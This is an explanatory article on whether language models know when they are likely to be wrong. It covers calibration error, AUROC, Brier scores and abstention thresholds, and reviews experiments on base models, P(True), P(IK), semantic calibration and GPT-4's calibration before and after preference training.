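# Do language models that answer expert questions accurately also know when they are likely to be wrong?

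## Accuracy, calibration, discrimination and abstention

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The questions in harder benchmarks normally take a physician, mathematician or working scientist to answer. The main result is nearly always accuracy, which is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, with refusals counted as not correct.

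A pharmacist who asks a model about a drug interaction cannot tell whether the answer is right just from knowing that the model is right on 90% of such questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one is less confident on the answers it gets wrong, its user has a warning that the other model's user lacks, but accuracy does not measure this difference. They also reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including releases such as GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

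Knowing an answer and knowing whether one knows it are separate abilities, in people and in programs. A student who has read two chapters of a chemistry textbook, and remembers which two, can fail the exam and still predict most of her marks. Her professor may pass easily but feel equally sure of every answer and have no idea which five were wrong. The distinction stops mattering only for someone who makes no mistakes, because there are none to detect.

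Well before chatbots, some neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a five-layer image classifier of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one from 2016, on a task with 100 categories of small pictures. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. During part of another training run, a network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues studied image classifiers rather than language models and do not claim to have proved what causes the effect, but their results show that better accuracy does not automatically bring better calibration.

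### Calibration

Confidence here means the probability that a model or a person assigns to an answer being correct. Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the answers are correct. For example, of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Formally, calibration requires that answers given with confidence p have probability p of being correct, for every p between 0 and 1.

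Nobody can check that condition at every value of p with a finite set of questions, so researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Expected calibration error, usually shortened to ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over those bins, with larger bins weighing more:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of those answers that are right, and confₘ their average confidence. Say a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 80%, so its gap is 0.10. The second has an accuracy of 50%, so it has no gap. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06. The model is also overconfident, meaning its average confidence (74%) exceeds the share of answers it gets right (68%). Some benchmarks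 square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

The choice of bins can hide calibration error. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 60% confidence and half at 100%, and is right 80% of the time in both halves. With a bin for each half, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.20 in both bins, so the calibration error is 0.20. With one bin for all the answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the measured error is zero. Real bins are narrower, but the effect remains, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins. One common alternative to bins of equal width is to set the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports this as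 a separate estimate.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. If a model is right on 70% of questions and gives 70% confidence to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Similarly, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated in a town where it rains on three days out of ten, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

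### Discrimination

What the constant forecast lacks is discrimination: higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve takes every possible confidence cutoff and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under it has a much simpler meaning, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. As a count over pairs:

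AUROC = (W + ½T) / (R × E)

R is the number of right answers and E the number of errors, so there are R × E pairs of one right and one wrong answer. W counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and T counts the ties. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. If every answer gets the same confidence, every pair is a tie and the score is exactly 0.5.

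AUROC measures discrimination but not calibration, the reverse of ECE, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that puts 99% confidence on all its right answers and 98% on all its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC, but anyone who took those numbers at face value would expect nearly all the wrong answers to be right.

Researchers disagree about which of these failings is worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, since a model can score highly on it even if its confidence numbers aren't meaningful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the confidence numbers that models state are often on a distorted scale, which can hide a good ranking. Which failing matters more depends largely on whether the user has questions with known answers. An engineer with a few hundred of them can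 correct a distorted scale. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities, corrected the scale on most of their datasets. Rescaling can't supply a missing ranking, because answers that all have the same confidence will still have the same confidence afterward. A person who reads "95% sure" in a chat window has no such set of questions and has to take the number as given, so the scale matters a great deal to her.

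The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts both properties into one figure. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a model gets the lowest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

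*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into parts for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. With answers grouped by confidence, the score equals the average squared calibration gap, minus a term for how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy *a*, plus *a* × (1 − *a*). Because of the last term, a model can improve its Brier score by getting more questions right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns that a lower Brier score does not by itself demonstrate better calibration.

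### Where the confidence comes from

All of these formulas require a confidence for each answer. There are several ways to obtain one from a language model, and they do not always give the same value.

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities can be used to measure confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve directly as the confidence in answer B. For free text, the probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so a long reply gets a lower probability than a short one. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean. Even then, the score may be low when the model strongly favors one fact but splits the probability among several ways of phrasing it. *I-CALM* (2026) cites this dependence on wording, length and the rule for combining tokens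 as a reason to prefer another source of confidence. Outside users of many commercial models also cannot see the token probabilities.

Stated confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80% sure" or "almost certain". Researchers can elicit it from any model on almost any task, but the answer depends on how they phrase the request. When stated confidence is misleading, researchers can't tell from it alone whether the model failed to represent its uncertainty internally or failed to put it into words.

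The remaining source of confidence estimates is the model's behaviour, including hedged wording and outright refusals. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. This measure is coarse, since ten samples give a confidence in steps of a tenth. It also fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer every time, because the model then looks certain.

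*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) shows how much different measures of a model's confidence can diverge. In its experiment, models first chose an answer and then rated their confidence in it in a separate step. Only later did they see the answer again and decide whether to commit it to a fictitious user or to abstain, meaning decline to answer for lack of knowledge, so the prospect of abstaining could not affect the rating. Four models that answer without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. The AUROC was 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a scale of labelled classes, and 0.51 to 0.68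 for confidence stated as a number, which at the low end is barely better than chance. Yet in nearly every combination of model and question set, stated confidence predicted the later decision to commit or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly expresses a readiness to stand by the answer. The gap could also arise if stated confidence were simply a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstained whenever it fell below some cutoff. Kumaran acknowledges this and tests it by removing from stated confidence whatever it shares with token probabilities. The remainder was still associated with the decision to abstain but had almost no relation to correctness. This answers the objection reasonably well for these models, provided that token probabilities are a good proxy for all the information the model has about its answer.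 Either way, a calibration figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure of confidence it describes, such as stated confidence or token probabilities.

A model's calibration also depends on how developers train it. They first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this stage pushes towards calibration. They reason that if the probabilities were systematically too high or too low, a simple rescaling would reduce the training loss, so training should remove the error. Their proof covers only a weak form of calibration, at a single cutoff. Preference training usually follows and rewards replies that people prefer, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many developers add reinforcement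 learning on checkable answers (RLVR), in which a program tests the final answer, such as a number in mathematics or the output of a piece of code, and rewards the model when the answer is right. Neither kind of reward, in its plain form, requires the model's confidence to match how often it is right.

### When to answer and when to abstain

A model with informative confidence can use it for selective answering, which means answering only the questions on which its confidence passes a threshold and abstaining on the rest. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if discrimination is reasonably good, also lowers selective risk.

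Abstaining when confidence is low can greatly reduce errors. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took an image classifier that was right on about 93.5% of test pictures and chose a confidence threshold meant to keep the error rate at 1%. On new pictures, the classifier answered 78.6% of the time and was wrong on 0.92% of the pictures it answered. Because they set the threshold using pictures whose labels they already had, they only needed confidence scores that ranked pictures well by how likely the classifier was to be right, not true probabilities.

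Where the threshold should lie depends on what a mistake costs. The question is old: *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) traces the first framework for an optimal rejection threshold to the work of C. K. Chow. For a question-answering model the derivation is short. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points, where L is the error penalty. If the chance of being right is p, then answering earns on average

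p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays only when this quantity is above zero, that is, when

p > L / (1 + L)

With no penalty the threshold is 0. With a penalty of 1 it is 50%, with 3 it is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%. Going the other way, a threshold t corresponds to a penalty of t / (1 − t). (An earlier preprint by the same team, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold; its own formula gives 3.)

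Most benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers, since they measure accuracy, which gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same zero. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues conclude that accuracy scores push developers towards models that guess. Exams for people have had the same problem, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE tests deducted points for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the average score per question is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, known as the net score.

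The right value of L depends on the purpose. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an expansion for an acronym does far less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator. They propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

A system that refuses every question scores zero whatever the penalty for wrong answers, and that score can be hard to beat. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which of the model Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On the trivia set TriviaQA, it raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% compared with a simpler confidence filter, and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. When they applied it without refitting to a second question set, NQ-Open, it still beat the filter but scored below a system that never answers. Their main grading accepted only exact matches with the reference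 answers, which can mark a valid answer as wrong. Even so, selective answering that works on one set of questions may lose points on another.

The rule also assumes that the model acts on its confidence, but a model could have useful confidence and not act on it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, treat forming confidence and comparing it with a threshold as two stages that can vary independently. They recorded each model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with abstention as an extra option. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. They also altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Shifting them towards the pattern typical of high confidence made the model abstain less, and shifting them the other way made it abstain more.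 So at least some models use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

That is little evidence about whether the threshold is sensible. The second-round prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and a different warning might well have moved the threshold. In Kumaran's later experiment, the four models had fairly similar accuracy on the SimpleQA questions, between 54% and 65%, but their abstention rates ranged from 9% to 72%. We therefore can't tell from an abstention rate alone how much a model knows or how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

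### Two models on 100 questions

The table applies the measures to two invented models. Model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives 80% confidence every time. Model B answers 60 correctly. It gets 45 right of the 50 questions on which it gives 90% confidence, and 15 right of the 50 on which it gives 30%. In the last three rows, each model follows the threshold rule, answering only when its confidence exceeds L / (1 + L).

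| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if it answers everything | 80% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Points with no error penalty | 80 | 60 |
| Points at L = 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Points at L = 3 | 20 | 30 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, since each confidence they give matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Model A's AUROC is 0.50 because it gives every answer the same confidence. Model B's 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and another 750 are ties, which count half. Model B's AUROC is therefore 1,950 / 2,400, or about 0.81.

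Models A and B have nearly equal Brier scores (0.16 and 0.15) for different reasons, so the scores alone don't show how the models differ. Model A's score is what a model with 80% accuracy would get by giving every answer 80% confidence (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). Model B, with 60% accuracy, would score 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) if it gave every answer 60% confidence. Its score is 0.09 lower because it tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

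At a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%. Model A answers everything and scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, while Model B answers its 50 confident questions and scores 45 − 5 = 40. At this penalty, A's additional knowledge is worth more than B's self-knowledge. At a penalty of 3, the threshold rises to 75%. Both models still answer the same questions, but A now scores 80 − 60 = 20 and B scores 45 − 15 = 30. B overtakes A at a penalty of 7/3, where the threshold is 70%. Once the penalty exceeds 4, the threshold is above Model A's constant 80%, and its best policy is to answer nothing. Model B can still earn points until the penalty reaches 9. Which model is more useful therefore depends on the penalty for a mistake as well as on accuracy, and a benchmark that reports only accuracy in effect sets that penalty to zero.

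Model B could lose its advantage if it were overconfident. Suppose it sorted its answers as before but gave 99% confidence on the better half and 95% on the weaker half. Its AUROC would still be 0.81, but its calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.37. At a penalty of 3, both confidence levels are above the 75% threshold, so Model B would answer all 100 questions, get 40 wrong and score minus 60. An operator with enough graded answers to notice the problem could recover the 30 points by moving the cutoff to 97%, but a user who trusted the stated 95% would still accept the weaker half.

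## Base models judging their own answers: Anthropic's experiments of 2022

The claim that language models mostly know what they know comes from experiments at the AI company Anthropic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a model can judge its own answers and predict which questions it will get right. Two years earlier, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, had asked whether three models of that time (T5, BART and GPT-2) gave well-calibrated probabilities on question-answering tasks, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no".

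The Anthropic team used four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Developers have since replaced models of this generation with far more capable ones, and they now train nearly every model further before the public uses it. This further training matters because a preference-trained version of the 2022 models looked badly miscalibrated until the team adjusted its temperature. The experiments are therefore evidence about what next-token training alone produces, and only indirect evidence about current products.

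### Lettered options and true/false questions

The team began with multiple-choice questions. They labeled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups, as well as MMLU (exam questions from academic and professional subjects), TruthfulQA (questions where a popular misconception can lead to a wrong answer), QuALITY (questions about long reading passages) and LogiQA (logical reasoning questions).

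The largest models were close to calibrated on all of these. In almost all cases, calibration improved as the models grew, and it improved again when the prompt contained five solved examples from the same task instead of none. Kadavath and colleagues plot these trends without tabulating the errors, so they show that calibration improved but don't give exact figures for how much. Their calibration charts count every option, including those the model rated very unlikely, and options that are given a 2% probability and are right 2% of the time make a chart look good. For expected calibration error, they counted only the option the model rated most likely, which they note gives a larger error.

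The model was much better calibrated when it answered with a letter than when it had to write out the answer in full, as in BIG-Bench's default format. A letter avoids the problem that a written answer can be phrased in different ways, such as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president".

Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because a model can choose among the options by comparing them, without judging whether any of them is right. The team tested this by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing it, and neither five nor twenty solved examples removed the bias. Outside an exam, all the answers a model is considering may be wrong, so this failure is probably more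 relevant to abstention than the good results are.

The models did better on true/false questions. The team took the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer from each multiple-choice question, and asked separately whether each was true. The largest model was well calibrated in this format on BIG-Bench, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1. It could apparently judge an answer without seeing the alternatives, at least when the answer came from the test's human writers.

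### Why size helped but easier tasks did not

Calibration and accuracy both improved with model size. This seems to conflict with what Kadavath and colleagues saw when they plotted the BIG-Bench tasks, which was no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

The paper's two findings are compatible because the first compares models on the same tasks, while the second compares tasks with one another. Suppose a small model gets 30% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions right, with a calibration error of 0.12 on both subjects. A larger model gets 50% and 70% right, with an error of 0.05 on both. Switching to the larger model improves both accuracy and calibration, but switching from history to chemistry improves only accuracy.

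A model can be well calibrated on a task it does badly, as long as its confidence is low there too. For example, a model that has no idea which of four options is right is perfectly calibrated if it gives each one 25% and the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. LogiQA was difficult for these models, but the large ones were still well calibrated on it. On BIG-Bench, calibration was good on average over all tasks but fairly bad on some tasks with many questions. A hospital that found such a model well calibrated on cardiology questions therefore could not assume the same for dermatology, even if the model was equally accurate in both.

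The trend with size also does not prove that knowing more makes a model better calibrated. Larger models may be both more accurate and better calibrated simply because they fit their training data better. The team looked for a causal connection between accuracy and calibration and found no obvious one.

### P(True): rating a proposed answer

Most real questions come without answer options. For these, the team had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". The team used trivia questions from TriviaQA, arithmetic problems, LAMBADA (supplying a missing word in a passage), school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and Python programming tasks from HumanEval. They sampled the model's answers at temperature 1, meaning in proportion to the probabilities it computed.

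P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones even when the prompt contained only six generic, handwritten examples. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated. They were typically near 50%, and on arithmetic nearly all answers scored above 50%, right or wrong. Twenty solved examples from the task being tested made calibration reasonably good. These examples improved AUROC much less, so they mainly corrected the scale of a ranking the model could already produce.

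A second version of P(True) first shows the model several of its own answers. If the question is who was the third president of the United States, the prompt might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and then ask whether James Monroe is right. Showing five samples clearly improved the ratings on tasks with short answers, but it helped less with mathematical solutions and computer programs, which are long.

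The team then kept only the answers with P(True) above 0.5, which is the right threshold when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. In the 52-billion-parameter model, these answers were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. The paper charts this gain in accuracy for each task and model size. The gain was greater in larger models, which Kadavath and colleagues take as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

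A widening gap is not enough to establish that, because a filter of constant quality also gains more when there are more right answers to find. Let *a* be the model's overall accuracy, *s* the share of right answers that pass the filter, and *f* the share of wrong answers that pass. Accuracy among the answers that pass is

*as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

A filter that passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy from 2% to about 5% for a weak model, and from 40% to 64% for a stronger one. The gain grows from 3 points to 24, although the filter is no better at telling right from wrong. AUROC, by contrast, does not depend on how many answers are right. The team ran models of every size on one another's answers and found that larger models had higher AUROC as judges, even of their own samples. Self-evaluation therefore did improve with size, but probably by less than the widening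 gap suggests.

The same comparison is relevant to a weakness the team reports, which is that models tend to find their own samples plausible. Even a wrong answer is one to which the model assigned enough probability to generate it. Models had more difficulty judging their own answers than judging answers written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model is overconfident about them. These models also had no explicit way to tell whether they or someone else had written a text.

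It is less clear that models have trouble judging answers because the answers are their own. Judges of every size found smaller models' answers easier to classify, so the 800-million-parameter model found its own answers easier to classify than the 52-billion-parameter model's. If stronger models generally make more convincing mistakes, that would explain the pattern without any favoritism. Either way, users still face a practical difficulty, because the model has to judge its own mistakes and not a weaker model's.

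### P(IK): predicting success before answering

Unlike P(True), which rates a given answer, P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is the model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly, based on the question alone. The models could not give this estimate without further training, so the team added a small output layer for it and trained the whole model to predict its own success rate.

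The team drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The best prediction for the probability of "I know" is then the share of right answers, here two thirds. The team also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped this after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

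A model can have a high success rate on a question without having the relevant knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. About three quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picks one at random will usually be right even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

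The table gives the results for the 52-billion-parameter model. The team trained the first version of P(IK) only on trivia, and the second on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and writing Python functions. GSM8K was in neither training set. To score the predictions, they counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
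|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and distinguished well between questions the model could and couldn't answer. The version trained on trivia also generalized to other tasks to some extent, with an AUROC above 0.5 on each. It ranked arithmetic problems even better than trivia, perhaps because it is obvious that adding two five-digit numbers is harder than adding 4 and 9.

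Its calibration did not carry over. On arithmetic, the Brier score was 0.194 despite excellent discrimination, and training on arithmetic brought it down to 0.042. On LAMBADA the score was 0.431, and a predictor that said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The trivia-trained version gave uniformly low numbers on LAMBADA, so a system that answered only above 50% would have turned down many questions that it could answer. On most of the new tasks the error was of this kind, underconfidence. GSM8K shows that training on more tasks does not reliably remove it. There the broader training improved calibration but turned an underconfident predictor into an overconfident one. (The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should, because the model failed most of those problems and low predictions were an easy way to score well.)

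P(IK) responded sensibly to information in the prompt, although the team had trained it only on questions without such information. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Across many trivia questions, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones. On GSM8K, showing more of a correct hint generally raised P(IK) further. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than good hints but still partly misled the model, and hints taken from unrelated problems lowered the score.

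These tests rule out the simplest explanation, that P(IK) is a fixed judgment about a topic, because the score changes while the question stays the same. They don't show whether P(IK) reflects what this particular model knows or how hard the question would be for any model. The team addressed this question by comparing two differently trained models, an experiment that belongs with later work on the same problem.

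### Calibration about meanings

P(True) requires an extra question, and P(IK) requires extra training. Kadavath and colleagues also tried the simpler method of sampling 200 answers per question and measuring how much they varied. On trivia, low variation was associated with correct answers. On HumanEval, the measure became less informative as the models grew, because the larger ones wrote many different programs that worked. The team concluded that variation was not a robust sign of ignorance.

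Counting answers by meaning instead of by wording avoids part of this problem. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. If 35 answers to a question about the capital of France mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. For trivia, a second language model did the grouping. For mathematics, comparing the final numbers or formulas was mostly enough. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its most common answer is right.

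It is not obvious why a base model should have this property. Training rewards it for predicting the next token, and nothing in the training objective mentions meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues, who work at Apple, argue that calibration about meanings emerges anyway, for much the same reason that Kalai and colleagues give for their weak form of calibration: a miscalibrated model would leave an easy improvement unused. Take the questions on which a model has confidence *c* in its most common answer, and let *a* be the share of them on which that answer is right. Suppose the model could raise or lower *c* while keeping everything else in proportion. The part of its average training loss that depends on *c* is then

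−*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln (1 − *c*)

which is lowest when *c* equals *a*. With 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, this comes to 0.696. Lowering confidence to 60% reduces it to 0.673. Training that pushes the loss down should find this improvement, provided that the model can easily learn to make the change.

The proviso is difficult to meet because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, the model may have to change the probability of its first word. That requires an estimate, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to answer "Paris", whether or not that answer is correct. The theory therefore predicts semantic calibration in base models that can forecast their own answers from the question alone.

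Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument in full, that a model is perfectly calibrated about meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume the other two steps, that training leaves no easily learned improvement unused and that an adjustment is easy to learn if the model can forecast its own answers, though they prove weaker versions of both. The first assumption gives one reason why language models differ from the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. People who train language models watch the loss and stop before it rises, while people who train classifiers watch the error rate and often continue as the loss on new pictures gets worse.

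### Testing the theory

Three predictions follow from this argument. When base models answer directly, their confidence in an answer's meaning should match how often that answer is correct, however they phrase it. Training on rewards or preferences may destroy this calibration, since the argument depends on the next-token loss. Writing out reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought) may also destroy it, because on a hard mathematics problem the model cannot predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

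The team ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K, SimpleQA and OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models, including most of those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a single phrase or a full sentence.

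Many models with further training were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example replies were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was then also trained on pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimization), was significantly less well calibrated. All three come from the same base model, so differences between model families cannot explain the result, although it is a single case.

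Chain-of-thought hurt calibration on mathematics even in base models, by making them underconfident. On a typical GSM8K problem, a model might reach the right number in 30 of 50 attempts and make various mistakes in the other 20. Its most common answer on such problems is right nearly every time, but its confidence, the share of attempts that gave that answer, is only 60%. Part of this underconfidence comes from scoring the most common answer rather than a single attempt. For a user who sees only one attempt, 60% may be about right.

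To test the mechanism more directly, the team trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to produce, straight from a GSM8K question, the spread of final answers that the model would give. Where the add-on succeeded, the original model tended to be well calibrated, as the theory predicts. The test needs no answer key, so it is attractive for subjects where correct answers are hard to obtain. But it covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one question set, and most of the failures are chain-of-thought cases. It is more convincing at distinguishing direct answers from chain-of-thought answers than at predicting differences in calibration among models that answer directly.

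Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error across base models that answered directly, whereas the 2022 experiments found that larger models were better calibrated. The results can both be correct, because the 2022 experiments measured confidence as the probability of a letter, while Nakkiran and colleagues used the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. Smaller models may have been worse calibrated in 2022 because they handle lettered questions less well. The improvement from solved examples in the prompt would fit that explanation, but neither team tested it.

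Some apparent links between accuracy and calibration are also just arithmetic. A model that is always 100% confident has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which is 0.40 at 60% accuracy and 0.10 at 90%. Its calibration error falls as it learns more, even though it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Nakkiran and colleagues saw little correlation beyond this effect among the overconfident models in their experiments.

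They did not test the confidence that models state in words, and their measure needs many samples for each question. Their theory applies only to questions that resemble the training data, and they expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where popular misconceptions may lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer. The large models of 2022 were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but the lettered options they were given included the correct answer.

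## GPT-4 before and after preference training

Most people use models that have been trained further after the base stage, and that training can undo the base model's calibration. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares the model before and after this training in two charts and a few sentences.

OpenAI gave both versions of GPT-4 the same subset of MMLU questions and treated the probability each version gave to each letter, A to D, as its confidence in that option. It sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training, OpenAI's term for everything after the base stage. These results include all four options for each question, as Anthropic's 2022 charts do, so they include many options to which the model gave very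 low probabilities.

The accuracy figures come from a different test than the calibration figures, though people often summarize the result as "same accuracy, worse calibration". OpenAI measured accuracy by running both versions on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, from law school admission to sommelier theory. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. Scores on some exams changed much more. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, while AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. The method also differed from the calibration test, because the models wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. It is still fair to conclude that GPT-4 did not become much less knowledgeable. On TruthfulQA, OpenAI saw large improvements after preference training.

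The comparison is dated, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times. OpenAI also disclosed so little about the training method that outsiders can't tell which part of it made calibration worse. Calibration also varied between models of that period for other reasons. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice material for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability.

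### The same comparison on newer models

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call poor calibration after preference training a universal issue across the models they examined. The most detailed recent figures come from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), which tested six models whose developers publish both the base and the post-trained version. As OpenAI had done, the researchers used MMLU and measured confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters.

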